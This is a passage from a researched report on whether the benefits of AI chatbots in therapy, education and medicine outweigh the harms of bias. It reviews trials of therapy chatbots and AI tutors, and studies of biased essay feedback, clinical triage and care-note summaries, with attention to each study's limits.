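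Sankar and colleagues found much more stigma in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. The more capable Claude models gave better answers, but their reasoning did not improve as much. Telling a model to act as an expert therapist usually made its answers less stigmatising but its reasoning more stigmatising. In particular, models playing a therapist tended to treat everyday worries as symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 did this least, with 18 stigmatising passages about the person with everyday worries, compared with 40 to 58 for the other models in the main comparison.

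The size of this effect is open to doubt. All the researchers work for BetterHelp, a company that sells therapy with human therapists and so competes with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the reasoning, including its own, and may have judged its own more leniently. The labels are also questionable. One new description is of a man who weighs himself most mornings, sometimes turns down dinners out in case there is no healthy food, and worries that a single cheat meal would make him lose control. The researchers wrote it to represent an eating disorder but counted it as stigma when a model said he showed signs of one.

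Newer models look better in some respects. Claude's final answers contain less stigma than those of older models, and the latest Gemini model almost always recognises a risk of suicide. But Gemini was also one of the two models that most often blamed people's distress on their identity, so a model can respond more safely without explaining distress more fairly.

### When users think a chatbot is biased

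Bias can harm people indirectly if it drives them away from support that would have helped them. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked users whether their chatbot made prejudiced assumptions about their culture, gender or sexuality, or pushed a single view of well-being. Users who perceived more bias also saw less benefit in the chatbot and trusted it less. Each additional standard deviation of perceived bias was associated with 0.30 standard deviations less perceived benefit and 0.11 less trust.

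The survey took place at one point in time, so disappointment with a chatbot could have made people more likely to call it biased. It also left out people who had already given up on chatbots because of bias. The link between bias and trust was clear only in Italy and Spain.

Trust seemed to matter less to some of the people with the fewest alternatives. Among users without a degree, those who trusted the chatbot more did not use it significantly more often, but those who saw more practical benefit did. People with low social status showed the same pattern, though the researchers consider that result tentative. Someone who can't afford a therapist may keep using a chatbot she considers prejudiced because it is available at any hour.

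### What the trials found

The best-known evidence of benefit is the Therabot trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe recruiting 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list.

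Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure compares the same people before and after using Therabot, so it includes any improvement that would have come with time. Moore and colleagues add that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians read every message Therabot sent and corrected mistakes. The trial therefore tested a closely supervised chatbot on the people it was least likely to harm.

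Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind, an app built for therapy, with ChatGPT, an ordinary chatbot. They assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with ChatMind, nine conversations with ChatGPT, or nothing for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced symptoms on a common depression questionnaire by about the same amount compared with nothing (d = 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

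Only 17 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 38 of the 60 who used ChatGPT. The main analysis included the dropouts, which guards against counting only the people who liked the product. But everyone knew which group they were in, and many came from a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so some probably expected a chatbot to help.

The trial was too small to show whether a chatbot helps some groups less than others. About 73% of the participants were women. If the ChatMind group had the same mix, it included only around 12 men, and it would have included far fewer immigrants or trans people. Participants could improve on average even if the people whom Goel and colleagues found models most likely to misread did not.

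Reviews that combine many trials suggest a smaller effect than Therabot's. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises an analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations, with no clear effect on anxiety. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would have milder depression symptoms than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. With a more cautious statistical method, the result was compatible with no effect. Fourteen of the 20 trials had serious faults in design or reporting, and few followed people for more than three months.

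Older chatbots that choose from prewritten replies may work just as well as generative ones. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reviewed trials with adolescents and young adults and found that the older kind had the most reliable effect on depression, while the effect of generative chatbots was not statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and almost none on anxiety. These results matter for bias because clinicians can read every prewritten reply before any patient does, which is impossible when a model composes a new explanation for each person.

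Short trials may also miss how the benefit changes over time. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, which covered 15 studies, most programmes lasted between a week and a month, and 15% of participants dropped out on average. In the one long-term result, reported by Yesil (2026) in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

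There is even less evidence on harm. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* that identified 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The review concluded that nobody yet knows how often bias occurs in these conversations or how it affects users.

### Compared with a therapist, or with nothing

Human therapists are biased too. In an experiment published in 2016, the sociologist Heather Kugelmass had actors leave voicemails for 320 therapists in New York City, asking for an appointment. Among callers who sounded middle class, 28% of White callers and 17% of Black callers received an offer. Among callers who sounded working class, only 8% of each group did. A chatbot turns nobody away at this stage, which is an advantage for a Black or working-class patient even if some of its replies are worse.

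Prejudice can continue after treatment starts. Moore and colleagues note that racial bias has led clinicians to over-diagnose some groups, and that stigma leads to poorer care. Goel and colleagues did not give their posts to human therapists, so it is unclear whether therapists would blame an immigrant's distress on immigration less often than Gemini did. The idea of compassionate othering came from observing medical students, which suggests that people make the same mistake.

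A human therapist has more chances than a chatbot to notice bias. She sees the client's reaction, can ask what is wrong and remembers the answer next week. Chatbots seem to be weak at adapting to the individual. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that scored a chatbot on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but struggled to fit its techniques to the person.

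Chatbots may also bring people to human care instead of replacing it. In 2024, Johanna Habicht and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to talking therapy in England's National Health Service. Referrals rose by 15% at services that used it and by 6% at similar services that did not. At the services that used it, referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, though few non-binary people had been referred before. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the chatbot, and the services were not chosen at random. The chatbot collected information for referrals and did not provide therapy. Still, the study is better evidence that chatbots can reach underserved people than any trial of a chatbot as therapist.

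For an adult with mild or moderate depression who would otherwise get no help for months, the likely benefit of a chatbot seems to outweigh the bias researchers have measured. The benefit is small, but only a minority of replies contain a mistaken remark about identity, which the user can correct or ignore. The case is much weaker for someone who could see a therapist soon. For people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, the Therabot trial provides no evidence of benefit because it excluded them, and the replies chatbots gave in tests are worrying.

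### Ban, restrict or allow

American states regulate AI therapy differently. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapy with clients, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. That year, Nevada also barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. A 2025 Utah law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits advertising and the sale of users' data.

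The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. It mostly does not review products that promise only general wellness, so a company can avoid review by promising less, even if its users are just as ill. When the FDA's advisers met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any.

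Supporters of a ban point out that therapists need training and a licence, and that they can arrange a hospital bed when someone is in danger. Moore and colleagues conclude that models should not replace therapists but could help with therapist training and paperwork. Bias is a further argument for a ban, because a popular model could repeat the same assumption to every immigrant who confides in it, while a prejudiced therapist affects only her own clients, who can complain to a licensing board.

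The main argument against a ban on therapy products is that it wouldn't remove the demand for them. People who can't find a therapist will still have ChatGPT, which is free and probably falls outside a law about services offered as therapy. That could leave them with fewer safeguards against bias, since a therapy product is more likely to include instructions like the ones that nearly eliminated identity-based explanations. But ChatGPT reduced depression about as much as ChatMind did, so users may lose less from a ban than the makers of therapy apps suggest.

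Regulators could instead allow chatbots for conditions where trials support their use and require a route to human help for everyone else. Goel and colleagues recommend that developers check for unsupported explanations about identity before release and after each update. This check needs only a set of posts, one added sentence and a model to read the replies. Researchers running trials could also recruit enough immigrants, for example, to find out whether they improve as much as everyone else.

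## Do the benefits of AI in education outweigh the harms of bias?

AI tutoring has raised test scores in several large trials when the tutor made students think instead of giving them answers. Researchers have found that chatbots write biased feedback, but they have not measured how much it harms the students who receive it. The balance of benefits and harms looks worse for marking and behaviour plans, where the main benefit is saving teachers' time and a biased answer can affect a child's record.

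Students mostly use chatbots as tutors, for explanations, hints and practice questions. Teachers use them to mark work, comment on drafts, plan lessons and write behaviour plans, which tell staff how to respond to a disruptive pupil. Products such as MagicSchool, Brisk and Khanmigo offer American schools quick, personalised feedback on writing. Personalising feedback requires giving the model information about the student, and much of the bias arises from that information.

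### One essay, many students

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested how a description of the student changes the feedback that language models give on an essay. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. They asked four models to act as an English teacher and comment on each essay to help the student revise it. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student has a learning disability designation."

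To find the words typical of each description, the researchers compared two sets of feedback on the same essays. For race, the student was described as Black, Hispanic or Asian in one set and as White in the other. For English learners and students with a learning disability, the second set had no description of the student. The researchers calculated a word's odds in each set by dividing the number of times it appeared by the number of all other words. They then took the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, which is zero if the word is equally common in both sets, and divided it by its standard error to get a z-score. They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score beyond 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

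In an invented example, "spelling" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of feedback to English learners and 200 times in 100,000 words of other feedback. The logarithm of the odds ratio is about 0.41 and its standard error is about 0.09, so the z-score is about 4.5. With counts of 3 and 2, the ratio would be the same but the z-score would be under 0.5. The method also adds a few imaginary occurrences of each word to both sets, which stops rare words from producing extreme ratios.

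After removing words about the essay topics, the researchers listed the 20 most distinctive words for each description, using only words that were significant for more than one model. They then calculated what share of the feedback these words made up.

| Description added | Some typical words | Share with no description | Share with this description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not meet academic standards | should, spelling, avoid | 10.6% | 13.0% |
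| English learner | formal, verb, mistake | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | powerful, excellent, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The share of words typical of feedback to English learners rose by 78% when the student was labelled an English learner. These students got more corrections of spelling and grammar and fewer comments on evidence and reasoning. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or learning-disabled got more praise and less substantive criticism, according to Tan and colleagues. A Black student might read that her personal story was powerful, while a White student with the same essay might read that he needed more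 evidence from the article. Hispanic students, much like English learners, also got advice to use correct English.

Part of each percentage rise comes from the method, because the researchers chose words that were more common under a label and then counted them in the same feedback. The 180% increase for Black students amounts to about two extra words in every hundred. The researchers inferred the lack of criticism from word lists and examples, and did not count how many useful criticisms each student received. When they analysed the two essay topics separately, the lists for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%, so the exact words depend a good deal on the essay topic.

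When the researchers gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, some of the same language appeared, but the differences were much smaller and less consistent than with labels. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 3, and newer models have replaced all of them.

### When praise does harm

A girl who reads that her story is powerful will probably be pleased, but the comment harms her by leaving out criticism she could use. If a classmate with the same essay learns that his second paragraph has no evidence, he can fix it, while she hands in the same weak paragraph again. This is a quality-of-service harm, and it is hard for her to notice because the feedback is friendly. If she sees the comments on his essay, she may conclude that the teacher expects less of her. Tan and colleagues also mention stereotype threat, which has held up poorly in replications,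 but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Nobody in their study read the feedback, so the study can't show that anyone learned less. Research on human teachers gives some reason to think that students benefit from criticism when they trust the person giving it. In an experiment that David Yeager and others published in 2014, 44 Black and White seventh-graders got critical comments on an essay along with a note from their teacher. When the note said that the teacher had high expectations and believed the student could meet them, 72% of Black students revised the essay, compared with 17% of those who got a neutral note. With so few students, the true difference could be much smaller.

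Good teaching sometimes treats students differently. A student with dyslexia may need shorter comments, and a student who arrived in the country last year may want more help with verbs. One reasonable test is whether the different treatment helps the student reach the same goal as everyone else. Simpler wording passes this test if it still tells a dyslexic student that her argument needs evidence, but not if it replaces that point with "Great start!" Some of the extra grammar advice for English learners may therefore be justified, but it is harder to defend when it crowds out comments on the argument, or when a model gives it to a Hispanic student whose English is as good as anyone's.

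### Teachers have similar habits

Schools have to compare a chatbot with the feedback students would otherwise get, and teachers are biased too. In an experiment published in 2012, Kent Harber and others asked 113 White teachers to comment on a poorly written essay. Teachers who thought the writer was Black or Latino gave more praise and less criticism than those who thought the writer was White. Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators hold back criticism from minority students for fear of appearing racist. They also cite evidence that teachers expect less of English learners and of students with learning disabilities.

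Teachers' marks can be biased as well. In a 2020 study, David Quinn had about 1,500 teachers assess a second-grader's story that mentioned a brother called either Dashawn or Connor. On a vague scale, about 30% of teachers rated the Dashawn version at or above grade level, compared with 35% for the Connor version. When the same teachers used a rubric with specific criteria, the difference nearly disappeared.

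A chatbot's feedback may be no more biased than the teacher feedback it replaces, though researchers have not compared the two on the same essays. A busy teacher may also comment on only one draft a term, so the alternative to biased feedback is often no feedback at all. But if all of a student's teachers use the same software, the student could get the same lenient comments in every subject.

### Gender and marks

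Some newer models still show bias in their feedback. For *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) had six models comment on 600 student essays. In one experiment, they told the models that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. They used an embedding model to measure how much the feedback differed in meaning.

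The difference between John's and Emily's feedback was very large for the small Llama 3 model (d = 1.19), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and small for GPT-5 mini (0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers left the writer's gender out of the prompt and changed gendered words in the essay itself, such as "he" to "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small amount (0.26 to 0.29), while the opposite change had no clear effect. If the models had only repeated the changed words in their comments, the opposite change should have had an effect too.

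These figures show that the feedback differed, but not whether either student got worse feedback. To assess that, the researchers read examples and counted certain phrases. They report that boys got more suggestions that left the choice to them ("You could have used...") and girls got more instructions ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). But the measured gap was slight. On phrases that support a student's independence, GPT-4o mini scored 28.0 for boys and 27.1 for girls. It scored only 25.5 for Alex, whose gender the prompt left open, so any disadvantage for girls on this measure was smaller than Alex's.

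A biased mark is more serious than a biased comment because it can determine which class or university a student gets into. In a 2024 study, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that runs exams, had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 school essays that human raters had already marked from 1 to 6. On average, GPT-4o marked lower than the human raters by about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian American students. The extra penalty for Asian American students is small, but it could matter to a student near a grade boundary. The human marks may also be biased, so the study can't show which marks were fairer.

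Other evidence on marking is thin. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, includes research in which ChatGPT 3.5's marks shifted with a student's race, class and type of school, but that model is long out of date. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that few researchers have examined whether models mark essays fairly regardless of the writer's first language. This gap is surprising because models could mark millions of English exams.

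### Behaviour plans and lessons

The best-known test of AI products made for the classroom is *AI Teacher Assistants*, a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children. The organisation asked tools from Google Gemini and MagicSchool how to handle a struggling or disruptive student, changing only the student's name (Education Week, 2025). Plans for students with White-sounding names focused on calming the situation, while plans for those with Black-sounding names recommended "immediate" responses, according to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*.

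The companies said they could not reproduce the result. The test used 50 White-coded and 50 Black-coded names, according to CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*. With samples of that size, a tester can reliably detect a difference in how often plans contain some feature only if it is at least about 28 percentage points, so a second test could easily miss a smaller real gap. The finding is a good reason for further testing but not proof that these products still treat Black students more harshly.

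A teacher, like a recruiter, would struggle to notice such a bias. EdSurge's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (2025) reports that each plan looked harmless by itself, and that the pattern appeared only when the testers compared many plans. The stakes are also higher than for essay feedback, because a plan that calls for immediate consequences could cause a child to miss lessons.

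A biased lesson plan reaches a whole class at once. Privacy International reports that the tools also produced lessons that relied on stereotypes and failed to correct the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. A teacher can see these problems, though, by reading a single plan.

### What the tutoring trials found

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in a Turkish high school in late 2023. Nearly a thousand students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

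Dolan (2026) found in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. They also believed they had learned as much as everyone else. This harm is unrelated to bias, and the 17% loss is larger than any harm researchers have traced to biased feedback.

Later trials with better-designed tutoring found gains. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria that randomly offered students at nine schools places in an after-school English programme. For six weeks, pairs of students worked with Microsoft Copilot on a shared computer, using prompts that told it to act as a tutor, while a teacher kept them on task. Students with a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those without, which would move an average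 student to about the 59th percentile. They also did better in their ordinary end-of-term exam.

The students without a place got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of up to 18 hours of additional English teaching. Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the others took the final test, although the result stayed positive after the researchers corrected for this. The researchers equate the overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations, on a test that also covered AI and digital skills, with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. That comparison assumes that students normally gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

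*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in England with a tougher comparison. The trial randomly assigned science students aged about 13 to 15 to four weeks of revision with Medly, an AI tutor, or to the same amount of revision with other resources. Medly users scored about 2.6 marks higher out of 35 (0.33 standard deviations). But 31% of students dropped out before the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group. AI software also marked the tests before teachers checked the marks, and Medly trains students to meet exam marking criteria.

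AI can also help a human tutor. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to tutors while they teach maths by text chat. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, randomly gave it to about half of 783 tutors who worked with 1,013 American schoolchildren. Students passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time if their tutor had the tool and 62% if not. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking more often and used less generic praise such as "That's a good try!" This suggests that whether a model reduces or produces empty praise depends on how its designers set it up. The study found no significant gain in end-of-year maths scores, but it lasted only two months and most students switched between tutors with and without the tool.

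*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial of the reverse arrangement, in which Google's model drafted messages and human tutors approved or edited them. Students with this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. Google and the maths platform Eedi ran the trial on their own products, and only 165 students took part.

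All these results include any damage that biased replies did to students' scores. For example, about 79% of the students in the Tutor CoPilot study were Hispanic, and they did better on average despite any stereotyped suggestions. This is the strongest reason to think that the benefits of careful tutoring exceed the harm from bias. But some groups may have gained nothing even though the average rose, and the trials measured test scores, not whether students felt patronised.

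### Who gains most

An AI tutor can help every student and still widen the gap between groups. If, for instance, well-off students gain 0.4 standard deviations and poor students gain 0.2, both groups learn more but the poor students fall further behind. The table shows the group comparisons that the trials report.

| Trial | Smaller gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| England, Medly | Eligible for free school meals, 0.28 | Other students, 0.35 |
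| Nigeria, Copilot | Poorer, lower-scoring and male students | Better-off, higher-scoring and female students |
| United States, Tutor CoPilot | All students, 4 percentage points | Students of lower-rated tutors, 9 points |
| Taiwan, adaptive practice | Students with experience of coding, 0.01 | Beginners, 0.22 |

In Nigeria, the programme seems to have widened the gap between richer and poorer students. Some poorer students had hardly used a computer before, so they may have spent the first sessions learning how to use one. Girls gained more than boys, but this may be because the sample included a girls' school that had been doing badly.

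The English trial was too small to prove that students eligible for free meals benefited as much as the rest, though people often read such results that way. The gap in gains between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 marks in favour of one to 3 in favour of the other, and a gap that size would be roughly as large as Medly's whole effect.

A Taiwanese trial suggests how AI might narrow a gap. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 770 students taking a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order. For the other half, software estimated how much each student understood from their earlier attempts and conversations, and chose the next problem accordingly. The students whose problems were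 chosen this way scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI.

Beginners accounted for nearly all of that gain, and students at less selective schools gained more than those at selective ones (0.17 against 0.04). The published p-values imply that these differences could still be due to chance. Even so, the design is encouraging because the software adapted to what students did, such as getting stuck on loops, and needed no data on their race.

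None of these comparisons covers the groups that *Marked Pedagogies* found models most likely to treat differently. The main results don't show whether tutoring helped English learners or students with learning disabilities as much as their classmates. Some older models were also less accurate for users who said they had little schooling, so a trial with confident, well-prepared students may overstate the benefit for others.

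### What schools can do cheaply

The simplest safeguard is for teachers to leave out any description of who the student is. Such descriptions changed feedback far more than names did, and they are easy to omit. Teachers can delete the name too. They should also find out what the software sends automatically, because a tool connected to the school's records may have access to a student's race, test scores and disability status.

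This won't remove every clue. In Du and colleagues' experiment, changing "he" to "she" in an essay shifted the feedback, and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models picked up a student's background from writing style alone. A fixed feedback format could limit the damage. For every essay, a teacher might ask for two comments on the argument, one on the evidence and one on the language, so that the feedback can't consist only of praise or grammar corrections. Quinn's rubric result suggests that specific criteria help human markers, but whether they help models as much needs testing.

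A school can run a paired test before it buys a product. It could take 50 old essays, request feedback on each with and without a label such as "English learner", and compare the number of comments on reasoning. It should also submit each essay twice with no label, to see how much the feedback varies by chance. The test takes perhaps a day or two of someone's time, and the school can repeat it after each major update.

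Common Sense Media advises against using AI at all for behaviour plans, because a good plan draws on months of observation that the model doesn't have. It gives the same advice about progress reports and the individual plans that American schools write for disabled students. Asking teachers to review the output is a weaker protection, since teachers tend to forward AI feedback with few changes, according to evidence cited by Du and colleagues.

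Withholding labels can make a chatbot's feedback less useful. If the chatbot isn't told that a girl has dyslexia, it may send her a dense page of comments, and a boy who is new to English may get advice on counterarguments when he wanted help with his verbs. A teacher can avoid much of this by describing what the student needs instead of the group he belongs to, with an instruction such as "use short sentences" or "explain the two most important grammar mistakes". But she has to know the student well enough to choose the instruction, and writing a different one for each of 30 students uses up some of the time she hoped to save.

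## Do the benefits in medicine and social care outweigh the harms?

Language models can make doctors more accurate, and this benefit looks larger than any harm that researchers have traced to bias. The case for a net benefit is weaker for patients who consult a chatbot on their own, and studies of the benefits seldom report whether every group benefits.

A patient might ask a chatbot whether a rash needs attention and may have no way to check the answer. A doctor who asks a model which test to order can check its advice against the patient in front of her. A social worker might use a model to condense years of case notes into a paragraph, but if she reads only the summary, she can't see what it leaves out.

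### One emergency, 32 versions of the patient

The largest test of clinical advice, by Mahmud Omar and others, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). One version of each case had no label, and the other 31 gave the patient a social identity or an income level. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic, TechTarget reports.

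The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. A review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models made mental health recommendations six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients with high incomes and no further tests for those with low incomes. All nine models showed these patterns. But Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional, so even at six to seven times the usual rate, mental health recommendations may still be few.

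### When a difference is medically right

Doctors should sometimes treat two patients with the same symptoms differently. Sickle cell disease is far more common among Black Americans than White Americans, so severe unexplained bone pain is a stronger reason to test a Black patient for it than a White patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illness affects 2% of men and 10% of women who arrive with a certain complaint. Suppose also that one symptom is five times as likely in people who have the illness as in people who don't. A man with that symptom has about a 9% chance of being ill and a woman has about a 36% chance, so an urgent scan might make sense only for the woman.

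Identical clinical details therefore don't prove that a difference in advice is wrong. Omar and colleagues also checked the models' answers against clinical standards, with expert feedback, and the review reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. That conclusion is most convincing for differences by income, because a CT scan reveals as much about a poor patient's headache as a rich patient's. The models' advice may have reflected what patients could afford, but a poorer patient still misses the scan if the doctor follows that advice.

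Mental health is harder to judge. Depression is more common among homeless and transgender people, and a few questions about mood might help them. But a transgender patient with a broken wrist may find a psychiatric assessment insulting, and a doctor looking for a psychological cause can miss a physical one.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied the same test to OpenEvidence, which tens of thousands of American doctors consult daily. The product bases its answers on published medical research. Across 100 emergency cases and 20 labels, its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental health screening varied greatly.

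| Label | Answers recommending mental health screening |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78–87% |

This bias is narrower than the one Omar and colleagues found, and an unnecessary screening usually does less harm than a missed scan. The finding suggests that specific published guidance keeps a model consistent, and that social labels influence it more when the decision is left to judgement.

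Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences when they tested five current models on medical triage, but they signalled race and gender only through names. Medical records often state a patient's ethnicity or housing status outright, so tests that use explicit labels are more realistic for medicine than for job applications.

### Advice that patients read

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) looked at answers to patients' own questions. It combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven American ethnic categories into 84 patient profiles. For each profile, the small model Llama 3 8B wrote 500 questions without knowing the profile, then answered them with a short description of the patient at the start of the prompt. The questions covered skin, breathing, heart, mental health and general complaints.

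The researchers scored the 42,000 answers for readability and tone. On the Flesch readability scale, plain English scores about 60 to 70, and lower scores mean harder text. Answers to men averaged 5.9, answers to women 4.8 and answers to intersex patients −3.5. American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the hardest answers to read in every medical category, followed closely by Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Answers about mental health were especially hard to read.

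By this measure, the answers were almost unreadable for everyone, which casts doubt on the measure. A second score implied that readers would need more than 22 years of schooling. Both scores depend only on sentence length and syllables per word, and together they imply sentences of about 41 words for men and women and 44 for intersex patients. Chatbots rarely write sentences that long, so the software probably counted bulleted lists without full stops as single sentences. If so, part of the gap may be due to layout. Repeating a phrase such as "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" also makes an answer score as harder to read without making it much harder to understand.

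Kondrup and Imouza report that the largest gaps were about twice as wide when they combined sex with ethnicity. Some increase is expected, because the extremes are usually further apart among 21 groups than among seven. The study did not assess whether the advice was correct, so a longer answer to an intersex patient could be more useful.

A language model that can identify medical conditions accurately may not help people who ask it for advice. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and others at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom invented medical scenarios. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or another method they would normally use. Users often left out important details or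 overlooked the right suggestion. The models are now old, but a patient who finds it hard to describe symptoms in writing could have the same problem with a better model.

### False beliefs about race and the body

In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and others asked four commercial chatbots nine questions about race and medicine, such as whether Black and White people differ in skin thickness. All four repeated debunked claims, a result that *Same child, different risk* cites.

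Some of these claims were part of official medical practice until recently. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula based on a blood test, and until 2021 a widely used version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, people can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the result falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 was recorded at 20.9, so she could not start building up time until her kidneys got worse. A model trained on decades of medical text is exposed to the old formula far more often than to the correction.

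Many doctors have held such beliefs too. In a 2016 study by Kelly Hoffman and others, about half of 222 White medical students and junior doctors thought at least one false claim was possibly true, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who endorsed more claims rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's and recommended less appropriate treatment for the Black patient.

It is unclear how often the latest models still make such claims. Sorich's results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, suggest that the problem persisted after the chatbots of 2023. The problem isn't limited to American models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, and one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

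### Summaries of care notes

A summary can be biased even if every word in it is true. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority's records and made a male and a female version of each. He left out texts that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Two models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two older models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

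Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure. Gemma used more words about physical health, mental health and appearance for men. It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once, and it used "complex", usually about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of descriptions, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman lived alone and was independent "despite her limitations". In another, Gemma named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

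Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. He found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities across all four models, so the gap came from omissions in the women's summaries.

The average difference is small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and the men's contained 674 more words about physical health, or about one extra word in every five or six summaries. But the examples show that the omissions can be serious in individual cases. English councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads that a woman is independent may put her lower on the list. Nobody made decisions from these summaries, so the study doesn't show that this happened. A visit to the woman's home might correct the impression, although people often followed biased advice in the hiring experiments.

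Llama 3's clean result also calls for some caution. The model had itself corrected the original notes and swapped the genders in them, which may have made the notes easier for it to summarise evenly. Rickman also cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text.

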